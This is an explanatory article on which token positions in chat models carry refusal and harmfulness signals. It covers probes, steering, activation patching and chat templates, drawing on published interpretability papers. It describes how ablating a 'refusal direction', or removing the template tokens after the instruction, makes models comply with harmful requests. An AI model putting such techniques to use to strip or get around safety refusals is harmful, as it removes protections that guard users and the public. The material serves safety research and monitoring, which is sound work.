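# Which token positions carry safety-relevant computation in chat models

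## How a chat model processes a conversation, position by position

A chat model is a large language model that developers have trained further to answer messages, follow instructions and, in most cases, decline requests that could cause harm. Software splits a conversation into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes an internal state at each token position. Some of these states contain more information than others about whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse it, whether a statement is deceptive, or whose instructions apply. Researchers read these states to build monitors and alter the states to change the model's behaviour. Both uses require choosing a token position, which is conventionally the last one, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Much of the evidence comes from open models,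 because researchers need the weights to access these states.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). Common words become single tokens, and rare words are split into several. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Llama 3, an open model family Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and averages 3.94 characters per token in English text.

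Like nearly all current language models, Llama 3 is a transformer. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. A stack of layers then modifies that vector. The smallest version in the paper has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers; the largest has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384.

Each layer adds its result to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and compared it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the state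 at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, a layer does two things in turn:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The equations leave out normalisation and the encoding of word order. The second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small network that processes each position separately. Only the first step, attention, moves information between positions. So if the state at a question mark holds information about a word three places back, an attention head put it there, either directly or through a position in between.

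An attention head works as follows. From the state at position $i$ it computes a query, and from the state at each position $j$ a key and a value. The match between query and key sets how much of the value at $j$ flows to $i$:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

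Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. That weight often goes to an attention sink, a token that draws much attention although its content matters little. The causal mask $M$ sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

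After the last layer, the model converts the state at each position into a prediction of the next token, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write a reply, it picks a token using the prediction at the final position, appends that token to the sequence, and runs again.

### One request, written out

Chat models receive conversations in a chat template, a fixed pattern of formatting tokens that marks who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the pattern for Llama 3. Each message begins with a header made up of an opening marker, a role word and a closing marker. A double line break follows, then the text, then an end-of-turn marker. The prompt ends with an assistant header that has no text after it, and the model continues from there. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, users need to reproduce the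 format exactly.

A developer sets the model's general behaviour in the system message. Suppose this message reads "You are a helpful assistant", and the user asks "How do I make a bomb?" The Llama 3 template turns these two messages into 27 tokens.

| Position | What stands there | Name of the part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker for the beginning of the text | start of the prompt |
| 2–5 | header-opening marker, "system", header-closing marker, double line break | system part |
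| 6–10 | You, are, a, helpful, assistant | system part |
| 11 | end-of-turn marker | system part |
| 12–15 | header-opening marker, "user", header-closing marker, double line break | user header |
| 16–21 | How, do, I, make, a, bomb | instruction |
| 22 | ? | instruction; last instruction token |
| 23 | end-of-turn marker | post-instruction token |
| 24–26 | header-opening marker, "assistant", header-closing marker | post-instruction tokens; assistant header |
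| 27 | double line break | post-instruction token; assistant header; last prompt token |
| 28 onward | the reply | tokens the model writes |

The two positions that matter most in the literature are the last instruction token, which is a question mark, and the last prompt token, which is white space. These tokens have almost no content of their own, so any information about bombs in their states must come from other tokens in the sequence.

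Other model families' templates differ in detail. In the templates that Arditi and colleagues list, Qwen and Yi also end the prompt with the word "assistant" and a line break, Gemma uses "model" as its role word, and Llama 2 has only a closing tag there, with no role word. Meta renamed the markers in Llama 4 but kept the headers and the end-of-turn marker. Positions can shift even within one family. Meta's example prompt for Llama 3.1 has two extra lines with dates in the system part, which would push the question mark well past position 22. Researchers therefore usually count from the end. Position −1 is the last prompt token. In Llama 3, position −5 is the end-of-turn marker after the request and position −6 is the last instruction token, regardless of the conversation's length.

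A reasoning model generates thinking tokens before its visible answer. In the example, these would start at position 28, after the assistant header, and if there were 500 of them, the first word of the answer would be near position 530. The state at position 27 would then predict the first word of the thinking, and there would be hundreds of states between the prompt and the answer, each of which can use information from everything before it. Some templates include the marker that opens the thinking in the prompt, so the last prompt token is that marker or the line break after it.

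### What each position can have seen

Changing "bomb" to "cake" at position 21 leaves the states at positions 1 to 20 identical in every layer, because the tokens there are the same and the causal mask keeps position 21 from influencing them. No probe at position 20 can therefore distinguish the two requests. The states across the whole opening of the template are likewise the same for any request. For that reason, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, leave the opening out of their analysis and study the part of the template that comes after the instruction.

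From position 22 on, every state can draw on the whole request, because the question mark at position 22 comes after all the other words. Zhao and colleagues start from this fact when they ask what happens between the last instruction token and the last prompt token. The five tokens at positions 23 to 27 are the same for every request, so they add no information about this one. If a probe finds one property at position 22 and another at position 27, the difference must therefore come from what the model does with the information it already has.

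A position can attend to every earlier word, but an attention head may give a word almost no weight, and then the word has little effect at that position. Position 27 goes through the same number of layers as position 22, but in each layer it can also read what the previous layers computed at positions 22 to 26. It can therefore build on a finished summary of the request instead of having to assemble one, as position 22 did.

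The model also predicts different things at the two positions: at position 22, what follows a question mark in a user's message, which may be an end-of-turn marker or another sentence, and at position 27, the first word of its reply. The states at these positions therefore probably differ, though the difference in predictions alone does not show how.

The causal mask also helps with monitoring. Because later tokens cannot change the state at an earlier position, a reading taken at position 22 is the same whether the model goes on to refuse or comply. However, that reading cannot reflect anything that first arises while the model is writing its response.

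### Two meanings of "token"

The word "token" can mean an entry in the vocabulary or a position in the sequence, and papers don't always specify which meaning applies in phrases such as "safety token" and "refusal token". For example, the end-of-turn marker is one vocabulary entry that appears at positions 11 and 23. Both positions start from the same vector in the lookup table, but only the state at position 23 can hold information about the request, because the whole request comes between them.

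Arditi and colleagues use "token" in both senses. Their "post-instruction tokens" are positions, 23 to 27 in the example. Their "refusal tokens" are vocabulary items, the words that tend to begin a model's refusals. For Llama 3 the only one is the "I" of "I cannot". To estimate quickly how likely a refusal is without generating any text, they add up the probabilities that the model gives to these words at the last prompt token. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the refusal token is the word "No", and the "refusal rate" is simply the rate of "No" answers, though a reader of their post had to ask to find this out. A claim that a model has a refusal token at the end of the prompt may concern the word the model is about to write or the position where the computation determines whether it refuses, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the second.

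### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. To train one for harmfulness, a researcher runs the model on prompts labeled harmful or harmless, saves the state at one layer and one position for each prompt, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. The rule is usually a weighted sum, $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where a high score means "harmful". The researcher chooses the layer and position before training. For the 27-token example, the smallest Llama 3 model has 864 combinations of position and layer output, each a vector of 4,096 numbers.

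A simpler way to find a direction needs no fitting. For a given layer $l$ and position $i$, take the mean state over a set of harmful prompts and subtract the mean state over a set of harmless ones:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every post-instruction position, which gives 5 × 32 = 160 candidate vectors for the 32-layer Llama 3 model. They kept the vector that worked best when they used it to alter behaviour, and called it the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula with $i$ set to the last instruction token, and call the result the harmfulness direction.

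The formula cannot show whether the names are right. In ordinary test data, the harmful prompts are also the ones the model refuses. For their validation and test sets, Arditi and colleagues ensured this by dropping harmful prompts the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse. A difference between two such groups may reflect harm, refusal or wording. Arditi and colleagues say their direction could represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger".

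Steering means changing the states while the model runs. In the additive form the researcher adds the vector to the state, $x' = x + r$. In the other form, ablation, the researcher removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. With a state of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), ablation leaves (0, 4). Adding the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, and ablating it made them comply with harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues took the vector from a single position but applied it at all of them. Where a direction comes from and where it acts are separate choices, so a vector from position 23 that changes behaviour when added everywhere does not show that position 23 is where the model decides. Patching, which replaces a state with the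 state from another input, can test single positions more directly.

Papers commonly report how well a probe works as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^{+}) = s(x^{-})\big)$$

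An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing gives. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold. A monitor that watches mostly harmless traffic can have a high AUROC and still raise far too many false alarms.

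A high AUROC can also come from the wrong cue. The LessWrong post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, about an open model family, points out that AUROC on prompts like those in the training data is often misleading, because a linear direction can track vocabulary or sentence structure. If every harmful prompt in a set contained "bomb" and every harmless one contained "cake", a probe at position 22 could score a perfect 1 by detecting the word, and the score wouldn't show whether the model had judged the prompts' harmfulness.

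## What it takes to show that a position carries a signal

When a paper reports that the last prompt token "encodes refusal", it may mean any of three things: that a probe can read refusal from the state at that position, that the model uses that state to produce its reply, or that the model computed the refusal there instead of copying it from an earlier position. One of these claims can be true of a position when the others are false. In the 27-token example, a probe might be able to read from the state at position 24 that the request is harmful, even though every later layer gets that information from position 22. Position 26 might pass the information on to position 27 without having computed any of it.

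### What a probe can show

A probe can show only that a signal is readable, and only once the researcher has ruled out that the probe is tracking vocabulary. A probe can also recover information that the model never uses, because information stays in the residual stream whether or not later layers need it.

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, measured this gap outside refusal. Four open-weight models played 144 two-player games with two actions per player. For each game, the researchers defined the incentive as the difference in average payoff between the action recommended by game theory and the alternative, against an opponent who picks at random. Linear probes on the last layer could classify the incentive as positive or negative in all four models. The researchers then tested whether the strength of this internal signal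 predicted a model's choices beyond what the payoffs themselves predicted. It reliably did so only in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which chose the recommended action about five percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in the signal. The base version of Qwen2.5, which has the same pretrained weights, chose almost identically but showed no such relationship.

The probes could also read a single payoff figure from the game's table in three of the four models, with scores of 0.80 to 0.83. Reading one figure requires no strategic comparison, so those scores show only that the prompt's contents are still present at the last layer. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because a linear probe misses information stored in a nonlinear form.

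### Why attention weights prove little

Attention weights alone don't show how much each earlier position contributes to a head's output. The output at position $i$ is the sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, in which each weight multiplies a value vector, and value vectors differ greatly in length. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on a token whose value vector has length 2. The contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.4, so the token with three times the weight contributes less than a sixth as much.

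*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) used this point to explain a puzzle about BERT, an early transformer. BERT's heads gave very large attention weights to separator tokens, yet changing those weights did not affect its predictions. Attention sinks show the same pattern in newer models. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head.

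Some sinks affect a model's output, so a position can't be ruled out just because it is a sink. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In the families where every layer can attend to the whole input, sinks among the image tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the magnitude of the attention heads' output. In Gemma 4, whose sliding-window layers can't reach the sink in the text, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and affected the output.

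A large contribution doesn't show which information moved, because one value vector can hold many properties. Leong and colleagues therefore used patching to test the shift in attention towards the template that they saw on harmful requests.

### Patching and the indirect effect

Patching tests whether the model uses a state, by swapping in the state from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. The size of that change is the indirect effect, which Leong and colleagues write as

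$$\mathrm{IE}(m;\, r;\, x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $r$ is the state under test, such as the residual stream at position 26 after layer 12. The model runs on $x_{\text{clean}}$, and the replacement state $r_{\text{patch}}$ comes from $x_{\text{patch}}$. The metric $m$ is a number that summarises behaviour, such as the probability that the model complies. The term $\mathrm{do}(r = r_{\text{patch}})$ means that the researcher sets the state to $r_{\text{patch}}$ and lets everything downstream recompute.

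Suppose a model complies with the bomb request with probability 0.02 and with the cake request with probability 0.98. If patching one state from the cake run into the bomb run raises compliance to 0.62, the indirect effect is 0.60. This is 62.5% of the total effect, which is the 0.96 gap between the two unpatched runs.

The effect of patching a position depends on the layer. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the state at position 27 after the last layer, so patching that state produces the full effect in any model and for any property. Patching position 22 after the last layer has no effect, because no later layer uses it. Patching a position can therefore be informative only at earlier layers, and the result should be reported with the layer.

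The direction of the patch also matters, because the two directions test different things and neither result implies the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls them noising and denoising. Noising puts a state from the harmless run into the harmful run to test whether the original state was necessary for the refusal. Denoising puts a state from the harmful run into the harmless run to test whether that state is sufficient to produce a refusal.

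Steering also intervenes on a state, but it adds or removes a chosen direction instead of swapping in a state the model produced. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to that direction at that position. This does not show that the model normally relies on the direction, since strong steering can create a state that no real prompt would produce. Different signals may also produce the same output. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request.

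### A toy example

A model with three states, each a single number, shows how much a patching result depends on its design. Let $I$ be the state at the end of the instruction, equal to 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The header state $H$ reads $I$, and the last state $L$ reads both:

$$H = 0.8\,I, \qquad L = 0.9\,H + 0.1\,I$$

For a harmful request, $H = 0.8$ and $L = 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82$. For a harmless one, every state is 0. The table shows the effect of patching harmless values into the harmful run.

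| Patch | $H$ | $L$ | Share of the signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0% |
| only $L$'s direct reading of $I$ | 0.8 | 0.72 | 12% |
| $H$ | 0 | 0.10 | 88% |
| $I$, with $H$ recomputed | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A researcher who patches only the direct reading would report that the instruction hardly matters, and one who patches $I$ and lets $H$ recompute would report that everything depends on it. Each would be right about the paths their patch could affect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses a similar three-node diagram to explain that changing a node measures its total effect, while changing a single edge measures its direct effect. The indirect-effect formula covers both designs, so readers can't tell from its name alone which one a paper used. Leong and colleagues hold the template's states fixed while they patch the instruction, which corresponds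 to the 12% row.

The model uses $H$, since most of the signal passes through it. But $H$ is only a scaled-down copy of $I$, so the 88% effect for $H$ is not evidence that the model judges the request at the header.

In this version the two partial patches add up to 100%, because the model is linear. Real models are not, and a refusal is closer to a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the toy model refuses whenever $L$ exceeds a threshold. The outcomes then depend on where the threshold lies:

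| Threshold | Harmful run, harmless $H$ patched in ($L = 0.10$) | Harmful run, harmless direct reading patched in ($L = 0.72$) | Harmless run, harmful $H$ patched in ($L = 0.72$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 0.50 | complies | refuses | refuses |
| 0.75 | complies | complies | complies |

At a threshold of 0.05, either route is enough for a refusal, so noising one at a time changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. At 0.75, the model needs both routes to refuse, so denoising $H$ alone changes nothing, even though $H$ supplies most of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases OR and AND gates, and recommend denoising for OR gates and noising for AND gates.

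Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two versions of patching differ by an exact quantity, the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

In the toy example, $a$ is the harmful request, $a'$ is the harmless request, and $M$ is the header state. The term $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output for the harmless request with the harmful request's header state patched in. If the output is $L$, the interaction is $0.82 - 0.72 - 0.10 + 0 = 0$. If the output is 1 for refusal and 0 otherwise, the interaction is $+1$ at a threshold of 0.75 and $-1$ at a threshold of 0.05. The noising estimate includes the interaction, but the denoising estimate does not.

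In real transformers, the residual stream gives every component a bypass, so interaction is possible everywhere. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance with both versions of patching. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in one word. The correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about year numbers, whose paired prompts differ more. Their bound on the interaction shrinks as the two prompts' internal states get closer, which favours pairs such as "bomb" and "cake" in an otherwise identical sentence over a harmful request paired with an unrelated harmless one.

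When researchers disable certain attention heads, previously inactive backup heads take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup compensates for about 70% of the lost effect, so only about 30% of the disabled component's contribution is visible. If a model has a backup copy of a safety signal at another position, patching only one copy will understate how much the model uses the signal.

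### Finding where a signal begins

To test a claim about where a signal originates, a researcher intervenes on a possible source and measures the later state instead of the reply. In the toy example, patching $I$ changes $H$ from 0.8 to 0, so $H$ depends on $I$. Patching $H$ can't change $I$, because $I$ comes earlier in the sequence.

A search for the signal's source can stop too early. If $I$ is a copy of something the model computed at the word "bomb", a researcher who never patches that word would wrongly identify the end of the instruction as the source. Looking for the earliest position where a probe succeeds doesn't solve this, because a probe at "bomb" may succeed by detecting the word, before the model has computed anything about the request as a whole.

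Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced refusal upstream in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. The researchers looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and the category-specific ones as harm features.

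They then multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured the refusal features' activations on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The refusal activations fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. As a control, they did the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features, which lowered the refusal activations by 5% and 19%. The probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, also dropped far more than in the control.

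This is good evidence that the harm features drive the refusal features. It is weaker evidence about which positions matter, because Yeo and colleagues changed the features at every token, including the template tokens. Their diagrams match features to words in the request, such as a "risky behavior" feature to "overdosing", but they excluded the template tokens when choosing those words because activations there tend to be large. In a separate comparison of jailbreak prompts with plainly worded versions, the changes in Gemma's harm features came mainly from the final template tokens. Some of the harm features' effect on the refusal features may therefore occur within the template.

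### Deleting the post-instruction tokens

The simplest way to test whether the post-instruction tokens matter is to delete them. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow. Refusals fell significantly, though they give no figure in their post. They inferred that refusal probably forms at those tokens in some cases. In their slides, they call this a "motivating observation" and say only that the model "may stop refusing". Their main evidence comes from other experiments.

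Yeo and colleagues also deleted the final template tokens and saw a large fall in refusals. On closer inspection, they attributed the fall to the unfamiliar format, not necessarily to a missing refusal signal. Developers train chat models on complete templates, so a request that ends after the question mark is an unusual input, and the model may continue it in ways that have little to do with safety.

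Yeo and colleagues therefore measured the refusal features with and without the template tokens. The features were most active at the end of the prompt when the template was in place, and their activation dropped sharply in both models when it was removed. They suggest that harmful words earlier in the prompt may produce the signal, which then becomes active on the template tokens, perhaps because developers fine-tune with the template. The measurement with the full template is the stronger evidence because it uses a normal prompt. The drop after deletion comes from comparing a normal prompt with a broken one, so the broken format could have affected the features as well as the reply.

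A later experiment shows that removal has irregular effects. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed different parts of the template from three small instruction-tuned models and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The figures below are for the models before any further training.

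| Input | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| without text-start and end-of-turn markers | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| without role tags | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| plain-text format instead of the template | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Qwen complied more often when only its role tags were removed than when the whole template was, which should not happen if refusal simply formed at the deleted tokens. Gemma complied only slightly more often with the bare request than with the full template, so it can refuse without any post-instruction tokens. Llama's results are more consistent with refusal forming at the deleted tokens, since its compliance nearly tripled without the template. But its compliance rose just as much in the plain-text format, even though that format ends with the label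 "Response:" and so adds positions after the request. Extra positions are evidently not enough when the model hasn't learned to use them in that format.

These removals also affected more than the post-instruction tokens, because role tags and boundary markers also appear before the request. They show that refusal depends on the format, but not which token positions matter.

Patching avoids much of this difficulty because the input keeps its usual template. The researcher replaces only the states at the template's tokens with states from a harmless request. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such swaps tend to keep a model closer to its normal operation than zeroing out states does. A patched model can still end up with an unusual mixture of states, such as a harmful instruction at position 22 and a harmless summary at position 26.

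## Refusal in the tokens after the instruction

Leong and colleagues hypothesised that chat models rely too heavily on the post-instruction tokens, positions 23 to 27 in the example, when deciding whether to refuse, and called this template-anchored safety alignment. The case for it combines their results with those of Arditi and colleagues:

1. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last prompt token, so whatever makes it begin with a refusal must be present there.
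2. A single direction taken from the post-instruction tokens controls whether the model refuses.
3. On harmful requests, the last prompt token attends more to the other post-instruction tokens and less to the request.
4. Replacing what the last prompt token reads from those tokens moves the model towards compliance. Replacing what it reads directly from the request has much less effect.
5. Therefore, the post-instruction tokens hold the decision to refuse.

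The first premise is true of any model that generates its reply from the end of the prompt. The other three rest on experiments whose results have more than one possible explanation. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a position can hold a decision computed at another position. There is good evidence that these tokens pass on a refusal signal, but much weaker evidence that they produce it.

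### The search for a refusal direction

The second premise comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had one candidate direction for each combination of layer and post-instruction position, and they used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose among them.

To score a candidate, they took the total probability $P$ of the words that usually begin a refusal and converted it to log-odds:

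$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

A value of zero means a refusal is as likely as not. The selected candidate was the one whose removal lowered the average metric most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to raise the average above zero on harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those instructions nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last few layers might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

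Removing the winning direction from Llama 3 8B lowered the average metric on harmful instructions to −9.7, or a refusal probability of about 1 in 16,000. Adding the winning direction to Llama 3 70B raised the metric on harmless instructions to only 0.13, or a refusal probability of about 53%, so that direction barely met the first condition.

The winners came from three positions:

| Position | What stands there | Models | Depth of the layer |
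|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | last prompt token | Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B; Yi 34B; Gemma 7B; Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 26% to 78% |
| −2 | the role word "model" | Gemma 2B | 56% |
| −5 | end-of-turn marker | Yi 6B; Llama 3 8B and 70B | 63%, 38% and 31% |

Arditi and colleagues searched only the tokens after the instruction, so their search could not show that the instruction tokens lack the refusal signal. In three models, the selected direction came from the end-of-turn marker, the earliest position searched, so a token inside the request might give a better one. The causal mask prevents the state at that marker from depending on the assistant header, which comes later, so these three models had computed the direction before they reached the word "assistant".

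Nine of the 13 selected vectors came from the last prompt token, but the scoring may favour that position, since the refusal metric depends on the prediction made there. The method also keeps only the best vector, so a vector from another position may have been nearly as good.

Later work has kept the restriction. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for finding refusal directions automatically, again takes its candidates from the last five positions, on the grounds that these tokens capture less of the request's content and that the model is preparing its first word there. This is a sensible way to get a clean steering vector, but it assumes in advance where the signal is. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still reads the refusal direction at position −5 in Llama 3.1 8B and at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B. It improves on the earlier labels by grouping prompts by whether the model refused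 them, not by whether they were harmful.

### Where the last prompt token attends

Leong and colleagues compared how six models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) distribute their attention on harmful and harmless requests. The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, because a longer request could draw more attention simply by having more tokens. This required a separate set of pairs for each tokenizer.

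For each attention head, they added up the weight that the last prompt token gives to a region $R$, either the instruction or the template after it, and averaged over the requests. The attention shift is the difference between the two kinds of request:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

If a head's attention on the template is 0.30 for harmless requests and 0.55 for harmful ones, its shift towards the template is 0.25. Most heads hardly shift, so the evidence comes from the few with large shifts. In all six models, more heads shifted strongly towards the template than away from it, and more shifted strongly away from the instruction than towards it. In one layer 17 head of Llama 3 8B, for example, the last prompt token attended to the word "tea" in the instruction on a harmless request and to "assistant" in the header on a harmful one.

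Attention that leaves the instruction has to go somewhere else, and Leong and colleagues give the average shifts for two models:

| Region | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| first token of the text | +0.150 | +0.0003 |
| rest of the text before the request | +0.003 | +0.005 |
| instruction | −0.178 | −0.050 |
| template after the instruction | +0.025 | +0.045 |

In Llama 3 8B, about 90% of the attention lost from the instruction went to the template. In Llama 2 7B, only 14% did, and 84% went to the first token, whose state is identical for every request. Leong and colleagues connect this to attention sinks and suggest that these heads are effectively switching off. They treat the Llama 2 result as a supplement to their account, but it can also count against that account, since Llama 2 had the largest shift away from the instruction and moved the least attention to the template.

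The shift may also be a result of the refusal rather than its cause. A reply about making tea will soon use the word "tea", whereas a refusal can begin with "I cannot" whatever the topic. A head that retrieves the topic for the next few words would therefore contribute less once the model was going to refuse. Matching the lengths of the requests does not remove this difference.

Arditi and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen 1.8B. They projected each head's output at the last prompt token onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. Those heads attended mainly to the instruction. This is compatible with the measurements of Leong and colleagues, who looked at the change in attention across all heads rather than its level in a few. A head can attend mostly to the instruction and still do so less on harmful requests. The mechanisms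 are harder to reconcile, because the heads that write the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B seem to get their information directly from the request rather than through the template. Leong and colleagues tested no Qwen model, so the mechanism may differ between models.

Attention may also account for only a small part of what safety training changes. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weight matrices from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training, for two pairs of models. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights and much less with the attention weights. An MLP processes each position separately, so this result does not single out any position. But it means that a change in attention patterns can be a by-product of computation in the MLPs.

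### What the last prompt token reads

Leong and colleagues ran a patching experiment to find out whether the models depend on the template's states. They needed a quick measure of refusal and built one from the last layer's state at the last prompt token, $x_T^{(L)}$:

$$m(x) = x_T^{(L)} \cdot d, \qquad d = \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\big(x_T^{(L)}\big) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\big(x_T^{(L)}\big)$$

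A high value of $m$ means the state resembles those produced by harmless requests, which the researchers take as a sign that the model will comply. The measure separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average. Since the two kinds of request also differ in topic, that accuracy alone doesn't prove that the measure tracks compliance.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request and on its harmless partner, and store the value vectors that every head computes at every position.
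2. Run only the last prompt token forward again for the harmful request. At each head, this token combines the stored values from the earlier positions.
3. Replace the stored values in one region with those from the harmless request, and leave the other region as it was.
4. Repeat this for more and more heads, starting with those that affect $m$ most when both regions are patched.

Patching the template's values in a few important heads moved $m$ far towards the harmless level. Patching the instruction's values did little, and in most of the models a wide gap remained even when the researchers patched many heads. They concluded that the core safety computation takes place in heads that process information from the template.

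This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Only the last prompt token is recomputed, so the template's states at positions 23 to 26 are still those computed from the harmful request, as with the direct-reading patch in the toy example. The small effect of patching the instruction therefore shows only that the last prompt token takes little directly from the request. It doesn't show that the request's own states matter little to the refusal.

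Recomputing the template's states would be no more informative. The template tokens are the same in both prompts and the requests have the same length, so replacing the instruction's states in every layer would reproduce the harmless run exactly, whatever the mechanism. Neither design can identify the layer and position where the model turns information about the request into a decision.

The design may also bias the result slightly towards the template. Leong and colleagues replaced the values but kept the keys from the harmful request, and the keys help set the attention weights. On harmful requests those weights already lean towards the template, so changing the template's values has a larger effect.

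The result is still good evidence for a relay. Most of what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, as measured by $m$, reaches the last prompt token through a few fixed tokens that have no content of their own. Disturbing the template's states while the models wrote their replies also weakened refusal, so the effect isn't confined to the proxy measure. Leong and colleagues also copied single states from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and one template position at a time. The states that did most to restore the refusal signal came before the last prompt token, mainly in the middle layers. This is stronger evidence than the value vectors gave, because the rest of the model recomputed and the instruction was harmless throughout.

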